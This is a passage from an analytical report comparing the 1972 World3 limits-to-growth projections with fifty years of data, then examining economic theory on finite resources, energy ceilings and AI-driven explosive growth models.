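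The critics' versions assume that technology improves at a steady rate. Nordhaus took his rate, h, from history. AI that speeds up research would give a reason to expect that rate to stay high or rise, and perhaps to expect resource use and pollution per unit of output to fall faster. It would be the most direct answer yet to the Meadows team's doubt that improvement can keep compounding.

However, the thresholds above depend on the gap between p and g, and AI could raise both. If industry grew 30% a year, resource efficiency, like energy efficiency, would have to improve just as fast to keep total use flat. A discovery that makes factories cheaper to build raises g without raising p. Faster research helps only to the extent that it favours saving resources and cutting pollution over producing more.

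The Meadows team replied to the critics that technology requires capital and arrives late. AI might shorten the development time, but it would not by itself replace the equipment already in use. If machinery wears out at a steady rate and lasts 14 years on average, the average machine in an economy growing 4% a year is about nine years old, and the economy has grown 1.4-fold since it was built. At 30% a year, more of the equipment is new and the average age drops to about three years, but the economy has grown 2.2-fold in that time. The average machine is therefore further behind the economy's needs, despite being younger. Cleaner equipment also takes up steel, energy and factory time that could have gone into expansion, even if AI designs it for free.

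Damage already on its way is even harder to undo. Simons notes that in World3 a pollutant can build up unseen until even ending new emissions would not prevent severe harm. If emissions have grown 4% a year for a long time, a little over half of all emissions to date occurred in the past 20 years. At 30% growth the figure is over 99%, so if harm takes 20 years to appear, almost none of it would be visible yet. AI might find ways to clean up such a pollutant, but someone would first have to recognise the problem from the harm done by less than 1% of the emissions.

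## How the 1972 projections compare with fifty years of data

The World3 team tuned its model to data for 1900 to 1970, so data since then can test it independently. Several researchers have found that most of the model's curves have stayed fairly close to the real ones. But some model runs that end in collapse have so far stayed close to a run that doesn't, so a good fit to date is weak evidence about how growth will end.

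### The standard run against data to 2010

Graham Turner, a physicist at Australia's national science agency, made the first detailed comparison. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compares three of the 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000. It uses eight variables: population, birth rate, death rate, food, industrial output and services per person, remaining non-renewable resources, and pollution. Official statistics don't measure all of these directly, so Turner used literacy and electricity use as measures of services, and the rise in carbon dioxide in the air since 1900 as a measure of pollution.

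For each variable, Turner compared the model's value and rate of change in 2000 with the real ones. He regarded gaps of up to 20% in the value and 50% in the rate of change as normal uncertainty. He also calculated the normalised root mean square deviation, which later studies adopted. This is the square root of the average squared gap between model and data, measured at regular intervals, divided by the average of the data. A result of 0.2 means that the model is typically off by about 20%.

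The table gives the gaps between the model's values and the observed ones in 2000. A positive number means the model was too high, and a range means Turner used more than one measure.

| Variable | Standard run | All technologies | Stabilised world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | 15% | 5% | −30% |
| Death rate | 40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per person | −5% | 100% | 25% |
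| Industrial output per person | 5% | 35% | 10% |
| Services per person | −5% to 30% | 35% to 80% | 45% to 90% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to 30% | −10% to 20% |
| Pollution | 15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run fits best. The run with all technologies fits poorly, mainly because the technological leap it assumed for 1975 never happened. Its poor fit doesn't rule out the slower, continuing progress that World3's critics had in mind.

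The standard run matched the data less closely on trends than on values. Its rates of change for the death rate, resources and pollution were all more than 50% off, although Turner concluded that it matched nearly all the data on both values and trends.

The data also could not test the mechanisms that make the model collapse. All three runs were still growing in 2000, and World3 reduces life expectancy by only 0.2% at that year's pollution level. Resource depletion was even harder to test because nobody knows how much was originally in the ground. Turner treated metals as unlimited and estimated the original stock of fuels at 60,000 to 150,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). On the low estimate, 76% of the fuel remained in 2000, slightly more than in the standard run. On the high estimate, 91% remained, which matched the run with all technologies.

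Turner (2014), in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, extended the data to 2010, except for the industrial output data, which ended in 2007, before the slump that followed the financial crisis. He again found that the standard run fitted best. In that run, industrial output per person begins to fall sharply in about 2015, death rates rise from about 2020, and population falls by about half a billion a decade from about 2030. He suggested that the early stages of collapse might already be under way.

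In *Is global collapse imminent?*, the economist John Quiggin (2014) wrote that it was "a pretty big call" to project a fall in industrial production in 2015, because that year was less than four months away. Using more recent figures, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) found in *Recalibration of limits to growth* that industrial production was growing more slowly but had not yet fallen.

The missed date counts against reading the standard run as a forecast, but not against the World3 team's own hundred-year claim. Turner also showed how easily the date can move. He repeated a test in which critics had changed three of the model's industrial parameters by 10% from 1970 onward, and output per person stayed level for decades before collapsing.

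Turner also checked the mechanism behind the collapse, the rising share of capital (f) that works at obtaining resources. He compared it with the energy return on energy invested (EROI), which is the energy that a fuel source yields divided by the energy spent on extracting it. If machinery uses about as much energy in the oil industry as elsewhere, then

f ≈ 1/EROI

He took the EROI of oil to be between 10 and 20, which makes f, the share of capital used for mining, between 5% and 10%. In World3, f is 10% when half the stock is left, and he counted this as confirmation. But f in World3 is also 5% whenever more than 60% of the stock is left, so his figures also fit a world with plenty of oil. An EROI of about 2 would be much better confirmation, because in World3 mining takes half of all capital when 30% of the stock is left.

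He also tested cheaper extraction, since fracking was opening up new oil and gas. He kept f low until only about a tenth of the stock remained. In these runs, collapse came one to two decades later and was steeper, because industry had kept growing on a resource that was nearly gone.

### Scenarios that barely differ

Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, repeated the comparison using data available in 2019 and the 2004 version of World3. She added two variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint, which is the area of land and sea that people's consumption requires. She also added a fourth scenario, the standard run with twice the resources.

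For each variable, the scenario that best fitted the data scored a point if it was within the limits of uncertainty. Tied scenarios each got a point.

| Scenario | Variables it fitted best | How growth ends |
|---|---|---|
| High technology | 7 | Moderate decline |
| Doubled resources | 6 | Collapse from pollution |
| Standard run | 4 | Collapse from resource depletion |
| Stabilised world | 3 | Deliberate limits |

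For two of the ten variables, no scenario was close enough to the data to count as a match. In both leading scenarios, growth stops within a decade or so of Herrington's study, but only one of them then leads to collapse. Herrington therefore left open whether a collapse was coming.

She also pointed out that the two best-fitting scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so data from 2019 could not show which was more accurate. For pollution, all four scenarios were about 20% below one of her two measures and about 60% above the other, so the fit depended far more on the measure she used than on whether the scenario ended in collapse.

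Small differences in the rate of change decided some of the points. The high-technology scenario won on human welfare only because its rate of change was 40% off, within the 50% limit, while two other scenarios were 62% and 67% off. Herrington warned that one more year of data could change such a result. The high-technology scenario came first even though one of its main assumptions had failed. It assumed that pollution emissions would be 10% lower in 2020 than in 2000, but carbon dioxide emissions rose.

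Her treatment of resources is questionable. She assumed that the fraction of resources remaining follows the same curve in the standard run and the doubled-resources run, because both start at 1 in 1900. But if people use the same amount from two stocks, and one is twice as large, the larger one loses half as large a fraction. If anyone had a good estimate of the original stock, this variable should therefore have been one of the few that could already distinguish the two runs.

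### Fitting the model to the data

Nebel and colleagues adjusted 35 parameters in the 2004 version of World3 to match the data. A program varied each parameter in turn, kept the value that gave the smallest error, and repeated the process many times. The error was a weighted average of the model's normalised deviation from the data for eight variables over the last 50 years, or 30 years for services. For five of the variables, they compared yearly growth rates because the model's units don't match those of real statistics.

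The standard run had an error of 0.332, the doubled-resources run 0.347 and the recalibrated model 0.272. The recalibrated model starts with 30% more resources than the standard run but still collapses between 2024 and 2030 because of resource depletion. World output grew by about 3% in 2025, the second year of that period.

The better fit came partly from implausible numbers. In the recalibrated model, 102% of working-age people are in the labour force, and cities and industry take about six months to develop new land instead of 10 years. Compared with the standard run, the fit improved for industrial output, services and pollution but worsened for human welfare, food and resources. The result also depended on where the program started. When it began with the standard run's resource stock, it ended with slightly less, and when it began with twice that stock, it ended between the two.

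All of these versions collapsed, which Nebel and colleagues took as a sign of robustness. But none of the 21 parameters they list as changed is in the table that turns depletion into collapse, so every version had the cause of collapse built in. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that the model is valid only for the rising part of its curves, and that resources and pollution, which cause the collapse, are the hardest parts to compare with data.

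They also noted that the United Nations' index of human welfare began to fall in 2019 and that the world death rate rose in 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic is a simpler explanation for both, and the welfare index has since recovered.

The most recent attempt, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* (Warm, 2026), uses motor vehicles as a proxy for the whole economy. Warm finds that industry is at its peak and expects population to decline from about 2030. But one product is a poor proxy, because car production can level off while factories build more of something else, such as computer chips.

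### Resource prices

Resource prices can be used to check for scarcity without relying on World3. If a resource gets harder to obtain faster than people find substitutes and better ways to mine it, its price should rise relative to other goods.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich, author of *The Population Bomb*, that raw materials would become cheaper. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. In 1990 Simon would pay any increase in the $1,000 total after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay any decrease. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

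Simon was right about that decade but also lucky. Prices were high in 1980 after a decade of shortages, and a cartel that had held up the price of tin collapsed in 1985. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) re-ran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the bet had lasted until 2011, Ehrlich would have won on four of the five metals. A longer period favours Simon again, as the economist Mark Perry found that a broad index of commodity prices fell, after inflation, between 1934 and 2013.

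Prices therefore have not shown the steady rise that worsening scarcity would produce, although the world now extracts several times as much as it did in 1970. This supports the critics' view that technology and substitution have kept up with depletion so far. It is weaker evidence about the future, because resources in World3 also stay cheap until 40% of the stock is gone.

### Decoupling

Economists call decoupling relative if resource use still grows, and absolute if it falls.

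The United Nations Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024* gives the best long-term record of material extraction, including metals, fuels, sand, gravel, crops and wood. The world extracted 30 billion tonnes in 1970 and about 107 billion in 2024. World output grew roughly fivefold in that time, so material use per unit of output fell by about 30%, or less than 1% a year. Most of that decline came before 2000.

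Energy efficiency has improved more than materials efficiency. According to the International Energy Agency, energy use per unit of output fell by about 2% a year from 2010 to 2019 and by about 1.3% a year since. In 2024 the world economy grew by 3.2% and energy demand by 2.2%. Each dollar of world output, at 2015 prices, now takes roughly a kilogram of materials and 7 megajoules of energy, about the energy in a fifth of a litre of petrol.

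These are all cases of relative decoupling. Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 835 studies and found that relative decoupling is common but lasting absolute decoupling is rare. The main exceptions are some rich countries that have cut their carbon dioxide emissions while growing, in some cases even after counting the emissions from making their imports. Vadén and colleagues (2020) reviewed 179 studies and found no evidence of absolute decoupling from resource use across a whole economy.

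Carbon has the longest record. Turner notes that emissions per unit of world output fell almost continuously for well over a century, while total emissions grew exponentially. He attributes this partly to the rebound effect, in which people use more of something when efficiency makes it cheaper. The record can't show how much of the growth in emissions came from efficiency, since output would have grown for other reasons too.

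Absolute decoupling of carbon is still the most encouraging result for the critics, because it came from replacing coal and gas with other energy sources as well as from using less energy. A country can change its energy source completely but can't replace all the materials it uses, though it can swap a scarce one for a common one.

### Growth faster than any in the record

World output has grown by roughly 3% a year over the period these studies cover, a tenth of the rate that defines explosive growth. The price record shows that miners could keep up with demand that doubled every few decades. World copper mining, for example, has grown 2% to 3% a year since 1970. Nobody has seen whether mines could expand fast enough if demand doubled every three years, even with plenty of ore in the ground.

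China is the closest we have to a test of decoupling under fast growth. By its official statistics, output grew by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2010 and energy use by about 6%, so energy use per unit of output fell by about 3.5% a year, faster than the world average. This suggests that fast growth can speed up efficiency gains, perhaps because more of the equipment is new. But China could copy technology from richer countries, which a world economy at the frontier could not do. If world output grew by 30% a year and efficiency improved at China's rate, energy use would still double about every three years.

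The comparisons with World3 are even less informative about fast growth, because they leave the delays uncertain. Nebel and colleagues got their best fit with a pollution delay of 116 years instead of 20. But the doubled-resources run, which keeps the 20-year delay, fits the pollution data almost as well, with an error of 0.39 compared with 0.34 for the best fit.

The choice of delay matters much more when growth is fast. If emissions grow by 4% a year, the pollution arriving at any time is about half of the amount being released with the shorter delay, and about 6% with the longer one. At 30% growth, those shares fall to about 5% and less than 0.1%. The data from 1970 to now can't show how long people would have before the rest arrived.

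## Economic theory on finite resources and automated growth

The historical record cannot show how an economy growing 30% a year would cope with a limited energy supply, but economic theory can show what the outcome would depend on. Economists developed much of that theory in 1973 and 1974, partly in reply to *The Limits to Growth*. They concluded that the outcome depends mainly on how easily capital and better technology can replace the scarce resource. Most models of AI-driven growth, however, do not include a scarce resource.

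### Why a rising price might prevent collapse

The economist Robert Solow (1973), in *Is the End of the World at Hand?*, objected that World3 had no price system to cut the use of a resource gradually as it ran short. Angry Bear's *Is the Ecological Salvation of the Human Species at Hand?*, a blog post that disagrees with Solow, quotes him calling the model "bad science" for this reason.

The owner of an oil field can sell a barrel now or leave it in the ground. The profit from selling now would earn interest, so waiting makes sense only if the profit on a barrel grows at least as fast. If owners expect it to grow more slowly, they sell more now, which lowers today's price, and if they expect it to grow faster, they hold oil back, which raises it. The market settles where profit per barrel rises at the rate of interest, so at 5% interest it doubles about every 14 years. Buyers then use less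 and look for substitutes long before the field is empty.

This works only if the resource has owners who forecast reasonably well. Nobody owns the air, so a factory pays nothing to fill it with smoke. Joseph Stiglitz, in a chapter of *Scarcity and Growth Reconsidered* (Smith, 1979), therefore distinguished air and water, which he thought governments would have to manage, from coal and iron. Solow's objection applies much better to World3's standard run than to several runs with plentiful resources, in which pollution ended growth.

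In 1974, Solow, Stiglitz, and Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal published three mathematical treatments of growth with an exhaustible resource. In *Growth with Exhaustible Natural Resources*, Stiglitz named three forces that could offset a shrinking resource: technology could improve, capital could replace the resource, and a larger economy could produce more from each unit of input. Dasgupta and Heal focused on replacing the resource with capital, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution.

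### How easily capital can replace a resource

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If the price of energy doubles relative to machinery and labour and σ is 1, firms halve the energy they use per unit of the other inputs, and energy's share of their costs stays the same. If σ is 0.5, they cut energy use per unit by only 29%, and energy's share of costs rises. If σ is 0, they can't cut it at all.

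Stiglitz's chapter gives the conditions under which a constant population can sustain its consumption forever from a finite resource stock without technical progress. If σ is above 1, it can, because production doesn't need the resource. If σ is 1, production always needs some of the resource, but the population can still sustain its consumption if capital's share of output is larger than the resource's share. If σ is below 1, it cannot.

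The condition for σ = 1 follows from a short calculation. Let output be

Y = K^0.3 · R^0.05 · L^0.65

where K is capital, R is resource use per year and L is labour. If output and labour stay constant, R has to change in proportion to K^(−6), so doubling the capital allows the same output from 1/64 of the resource. Suppose capital is worth three years of output and never wears out, and society invests 5% of its output each year. Capital then grows each year by a sixtieth of its starting value. Total resource use from now to the end of time is

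∫ R₀(1 + t/60)^(−6) dt = 12R₀

A stock equal to 12 years of today's use would support today's output forever. The total resource use needed is finite because capital's exponent (0.3) is larger than the resource's (0.05). If the exponents were equal, no finite stock would be enough.

This is also a good reason to doubt the equation. If R is energy, the equation implies that twice as many machines could make the same goods with 1/64 of the power. Herman Daly and Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, two economists who also wrote for Smith, held that physical laws make natural resources essential and that conventional models needed substantial changes to reflect this. Georgescu-Roegen called the view that those models could deal with the problem unchanged "dangerously false".

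Technical progress is a more plausible way to sustain output with a finite resource. If output is constant, any steady fall in resource use per unit of output is enough in principle, but a slower fall requires a larger initial stock or lower initial use.

### Output with a fixed supply of energy

A limit on a flow such as sunlight caps output instead of making it decline. Suppose energy accounts for 5% of costs today, and let Y, E and X stand for output, energy and everything else, each as a multiple of its present level. If the elasticity of substitution is constant,

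Y = [0.05E^ρ + 0.95X^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Now hold energy at E = 1 and let everything else grow without bound. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so X^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches

0.05^(1/ρ) = 20^(σ/(1 − σ))

If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output stops growing at 20 times today's level. If σ is 0.2, then ρ is −4 and output stops growing at about 2.1 times today's level (the fourth root of 20).

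| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output (today = 1) | Years to reach it at 30% growth | Years to reach it at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 5 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11 | 101 |
| 0.7 | about 1,100 | 27 | 236 |
| 0.8 | 160,000 | 46 | 405 |

So if σ is 0.5, a fixed energy supply could still allow about eleven years of explosive growth, but the other inputs would have to grow faster and faster. After ten years of 30% growth, output would be 14 times its current level and the other inputs 42 times theirs.

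If the other inputs grow at a constant rate g instead, output slows down on the way to the cap. Growth of output equals g times the share of costs that goes to inputs other than energy. When σ is 0.5, energy's share works out at 0.05Y, so

dY/dt = gY(1 − Y/20)

This is the logistic equation with a limit of 20 times today's output, so the growth rate has halved by the time output reaches ten times today's level. The price of energy, measured in goods, rises with the square of output, so it is 100 times higher at that point. That gives people a strong incentive to build more power stations long before output reaches the limit.

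The cap on output rises with the energy supply. Suppose everything else grows 30% a year and σ is 0.5. With fixed energy, output reaches 8 times today's level after ten years and 18 times after twenty. If energy grows 10% a year, output reaches 11 times today's level after ten years and 80 times after twenty. In the long run, output can grow only as fast as the energy supply and energy efficiency combined. When σ is 0.5, growth takes a decade or two to slow to that rate.

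### Evidence on the elasticity

Energy's 5% share shows how much a small change in energy use would affect output today. It is almost no guide to the elasticity σ, which matters far more for the cap. Stiglitz's chapter suggests looking at how the shares have changed. If σ were well below 1, a resource that became scarcer should have taken a rapidly rising share of income. Over the century before the chapter was written, the shares had mostly changed little. Land's share had fallen far below its earlier high of 50%, even though there were many more people per hectare.

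Land's share could have fallen because other inputs replace it easily, or because better farming increased the effective amount of land. The second explanation is compatible with a low elasticity of substitution, and it would mean that land's share could rise again if progress in farming slowed while the rest of the economy sped up.

Stiglitz also noted that the elasticity of substitution need not be constant. Firms make the easy savings first, so they might easily replace the first tenth of their energy but be unable to replace the last tenth. The elasticity could instead rise if scarcity drove industry to a completely different technology. Lasting growth depends on the elasticity when the resource is very scarce, which nobody has observed. He suspected that the statistical errors would be large enough for optimists and pessimists to go on arguing.

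The elasticity for a whole economy is also higher than for any one industry. Even if smelters and hairdressers each need a fixed amount of energy per unit of output, people can buy fewer metal goods and more haircuts. This shift helps an economy that sells mostly services, but it would help much less in an industrial explosion, where the point of growth is to build more factories, power stations and robots.

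### What changes when capital can do labour's work

The energy example assumes that "everything else" grows without bound, but today it can't, because it includes labour. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu of Epoch AI argue that this is why earlier inventions such as electricity and computers did not speed up growth for long, whereas AI that could replace workers might.

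For centuries, growth accelerated because more people had more ideas, which raised output and fed still more people. This feedback loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have smaller families. In his 2021 report on explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu build on, Tom Davidson argues that AI could restore the loop, since output could be spent on more chips to run more AI researchers.

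Their main model has two equations:

Y = AK^β

(1/A) · dA/dt ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

Here A is technology, K is capital (including AI workers), and I is investment in research. The exponent λ measures how much extra research money speeds up discovery, and φ measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. Growth accelerates if

λ/φ + β > 1

For the United States, they take λ/φ to be about 0.32, from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Doubling research effort would therefore eventually make technology about 25% better. If better technology were the only thing increasing research effort, progress would slow down, since 0.32 is less than 1. But if doubling capital also doubles output (β = 1), doubling both capital and research effort gives about two and a half times the output. Investing that output more than doubles the inputs again, so each doubling comes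 sooner than the last.

In the equations, such growth reaches infinity at a definite date. If the first doubling took 20 years and each later one took a fifth less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into 100 years. Since that is impossible, something outside the model has to stop the growth, so the equations can show that growth would speed up but not how far.

A second model needs no technical progress at all. It assumes that the economy can buy AI workers at a constant price and machinery for them to use. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output grows more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs less than

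$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. To estimate the cost, they assumed that matching a human brain takes 10^15 operations a second, which came to about $15,000 of computing at 2023 prices. An investment rate of 20%, which is normal for a rich country, would then be enough. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing, growth falls well short of 30% at those prices, though they expected hardware prices to halve every two and a half years or so.

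The weak assumption is that the price of an AI worker stays constant, so that the billionth costs the same to build and run as the first and chips and electricity never become scarce. The estimate also leaves out the cost of robots, which AI would need for physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge both problems. With a limited power supply, the price of an AI worker would rise as their number grew, and growth would slow as in the energy example.

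### Land, energy and capital in the review

Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including that inputs such as land and energy cannot expand as fast as AI workers. In the first model, an input that cannot grow reduces β, because doubling only the other inputs less than doubles output. Growth still accelerates as long as β is above 0.68. If σ is 1, fixed inputs would therefore have to make up more than 32% of costs to prevent acceleration, and energy's share is far below that.

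If σ is below 1, however, energy's share rises as energy becomes scarce. When σ is 0.5, the share rises from 5% to 32% once everything else has grown about ninefold relative to energy. If energy were fixed and the other inputs grew 30% a year, that would take a little over eight years. Growth would then stop accelerating and become slower and slower, but output would keep rising because research in this model makes every input more productive, including energy.

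To judge how much room is left for growth, they compare present use of land and energy with the amount available. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, which leaves room for a bit less than a hundredfold expansion. They put human energy use at about 0.1% of incoming sunlight in one passage and 0.01% in another, and the lower figure is closer to the usual estimates. Energy use could therefore expand a thousandfold or more.

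They conclude that output could rise about a hundredfold even if land and energy use had to rise in proportion. At 30% growth a year, this would take about 18 years. The estimate is cautious in that it assumes no efficiency gains or substitution, but it covers only how far output could rise, not how fast. Energy use would have to grow 30% a year throughout, compared with about 2% now.

They discuss the speed of building as part of capital. They find that delays in investment would prevent explosive growth only if capital adjusted much more slowly than the rest of the economy grew. They point to China, whose growth briefly reached about 15% a year. The threshold for explosive growth is twice that, and they think AI could help to reach it. This judgement has little evidence behind it, since China was catching up with richer countries.

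They also estimated the risk from the historical record alone. Growth rates have risen by about one and a half orders of magnitude (powers of ten) since farming began, and one new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population stopped keeping up. From this, a standard rule for rare events gives a 40% chance of another bottleneck before growth speeds up by one more order of magnitude. They think the real chance is substantially lower, because current estimates of β are well above 0.68. But those estimates come from economies with cheap energy, so they may not apply to one that is short of it.

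They worry even less about absolute physical limits. They calculate that computers on Earth could in principle do enough arithmetic to simulate 10^17 workers, about ten million times the present population. If each simulated worker needed as much energy as a person uses today, energy would limit the number to between a thousand and ten thousand times the present population.

They rated regulation, slow automation, difficulty controlling AI, and shortages of land, energy or capital as each unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They did not simply multiply the probabilities, because one cause could make several of these obstacles worse at once. Overall, they estimated that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most human work.

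### Tasks that resist automation

A task that AI cannot do limits output in the same way as a fixed supply of energy. Suppose a fraction f of all tasks still needs people, while AI does the rest almost for free. If workers stay where they are, the formula for the energy cap applies, with f in place of 0.05. If displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, more labour goes into each of them, and Erdil and Besiroglu find that output rises by a factor of

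f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

If a tenth of tasks need people and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, output rises tenfold when workers stay in their current tasks and a hundredfold when they all move to the tasks that need people. Under assumptions described as pessimistic, with a quarter of tasks needing people and σ at one third, output rises eightfold if workers move. That is equivalent to about eight years of growth at 30% a year, or 30 years at about 7%.

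Growth therefore depends heavily on how quickly AI takes over the last tasks. If σ = 0.5 and workers are free to move, output is proportional to 1/f², where f is the share of tasks left to workers. If AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, growth starts slowly and then explodes. Going from 50% of tasks left to 49% raises output by 4%, but going from 5% to 4% raises it by 56%. If AI instead takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady. To keep output growing 30% a year, the remaining share would have to halve about every five years.

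In 2018, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that an economy can grow at a steady rate even with nearly complete automation, because the few tasks that are still hard to improve limit overall growth. The economist Charles Jones described growth as depending on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that live music and other services get relatively more expensive as factories become more productive. Energy limits can add to this effect, because automated tasks are almost free only while computing and power are plentiful.

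Samuel Hammond quotes both in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a response to Erdil and Besiroglu. He argues that their result comes from assuming that output rises at least in proportion to capital and AI labour. If returns are even slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if they are slightly higher, output accelerates towards infinity. Groth and Schou (2002) describe the same "knife-edge character" in standard growth models, which need exactly constant returns to the inputs an economy can produce. They added a non-renewable resource to test whether it made the models more robust.

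The criticism is less damaging than it looks, because growth accelerates under Erdil and Besiroglu's condition for any β above 0.68, provided that their figure for research holds. Hammond doubts that it would hold. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time just to keep growth constant. Hammond expects the returns to shrink towards zero without a major breakthrough.

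The two sides interpret the same study differently. Doubling research effort every 13 years is hard with human researchers, and slower population growth makes it harder, but it would be easy with AI researchers because computing capacity is currently doubling in less than a year. Hammond's case is therefore stronger if research needs slow physical experiments, which extra AI researchers could not speed up much.

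Hammond's other main objection is that people have to want what the economy produces. They have only 24 hours a day in which to consume, and the comedian Jay Leno, for example, cannot drive all his cars. If owners spent all their income on more factories, he argues, production would outrun demand and profits would collapse. Erdil and Besiroglu answer the general point about human preferences in two ways. First, they estimate that output could still rise by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand even if people insist on human labour for 5–10% of tasks. Second, they argue that chip production, energy use or military strength could grow explosively even if GDP did not.

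The second answer matters more for physical limits, which depend on how much industry there is, whether or not anyone enjoys its products. A government that wanted weapons, or a company that wanted computing power, could keep buying factories after consumers no longer wanted more goods. Hammond expects growth to speed up dramatically but temporarily, ending at a higher standard of living, and struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year being sustained even with cheap fusion power.

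### What economists project

Projections of AI's effect differ partly because they assume different kinds of AI. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given inputs, by about 0.7% over ten years. He added up the effects task by task, so the gain is roughly the share of the economy's work that AI affects multiplied by the saving on that work. For example, if AI cut costs by 15% on tasks worth 5% of output, the gain would be 0.75%.

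Acemoglu's estimate of under 0.1% extra growth a year depends mostly on how many tasks one assumes AI can do profitably within ten years. It can be right about AI that helps with some tasks without applying to AI that does nearly all of them. Davidson's 2021 report, by contrast, gave explosive growth a 30% chance this century, assuming sufficiently advanced AI. Acemoglu's reasoning doesn't include a resource limit either, and none would matter at the low growth rate he estimates.

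In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, tried to infer expected growth from what companies spend. They added up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. The companies' forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, and the Wachters estimate $1,090 billion for 2027.

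They assume that the companies invest only if they expect to at least break even. Equipment in the AI sector wears out at 25% a year, so spending of $155 billion in 2022 implies a stock of about $620 billion if it was just replacing what wore out. Companies want capital in proportion to productivity. The $2,452 billion of spending from 2024 to 2027 has to cover both the expansion and the wear, so productivity in the sector must have risen by a factor of

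(2,452/620 + 0.75)/1.75 ≈ 2.7

They then suppose that another jump of the same size has a 50% chance of happening in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of output | Implied AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 8% | 141 gigawatts |
| One | 50% | 20% | 19% | 380 gigawatts |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 39% | 1,020 gigawatts |

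An extra 58% over seven years is about 7% a year, several times the normal growth rate of a rich country and about a quarter of the threshold for explosive growth. Wachter and Wachter call this case the "singularity", although its growth would be slower than Japan's between 1945 and 1970, when output per person rose tenfold.

Their headline figure of about 7% a year in the long run is the expected growth of the AI sector. The whole economy approaches that rate only as AI's share of output nears 100%. They derive the figure from share prices. In May 2026 American companies paid dividends of about 1% of their market value, so if investors require a return of about 8% after inflation, the other 7% has to come from growth. But companies also return a lot of money by buying back their own shares. Counting buybacks would lower the implied growth in total payouts, perhaps by a percentage point or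 more.

All of this measures what managers and investors believe. Wachter and Wachter point out that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which each company expects to win a market that only one can have. Their model does not include energy, and they calculate the gigawatts afterwards at a cost of $12.5 billion each. If data centres ran continuously, 1,020 gigawatts would take more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates, but the model does not include any rise in power prices as demand grows.

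### Which models contain a natural resource

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is one of the few models of AI and growth that allow for resource limits. Users choose the assumptions, and the model simulates how investment in chips and research automates tasks and raises output, which funds more investment. Users can add a fixed input that represents land or natural resources. The model also allows energy supply and the heat from computers to limit the growth of computing. It leaves out technical progress outside AI, so it counts better mines or more efficient furnaces only if they result from AI doing more of the work.

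| Model | Natural resource | What can hold growth back |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz | A finite stock that production needs | Slow technical progress or poor substitutes |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, research feedback | None, but a fixed input would lower β | β below 0.68 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, AI workers at a constant price | None | Expensive AI workers or low investment |
| *GATE* | An optional fixed input, and limits on energy and heat for computing | Those limits, slow investment, or tasks that resist automation |
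| Wachter and Wachter | None | No further jumps in AI productivity |

None of these models is built to produce overshoot and collapse. *GATE* calculates the best path for an imaginary planner who, in the basic version, knows the future and slows down before reaching a limit. Its optional uncertainty is about how much computing automation will take, and it does not include delayed environmental damage. Stiglitz likewise worked out the best rate at which to use up a resource. Economists chose these methods so they could compare real economies with an ideal one.

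World3 assumes the opposite, that nobody looks ahead. Real companies fall between the two, since they plan for shortages but can be badly wrong about them. None of these growth models has an equation for what would happen after such a mistake.

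## Physical ceilings on energy, heat and computation

A fixed energy supply could cap output at a level that depends on how much energy people could ever use. Physicists can estimate that amount without predicting future technology, because sunlight reaches the Earth at a known rate and every machine gives off heat. The ceilings are thousands of times higher than current energy use, but steady growth would reach them in about 400 years at the historical rate, and in roughly a century if energy use by data centres kept growing at its recent rate.

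### Sunlight and waste heat

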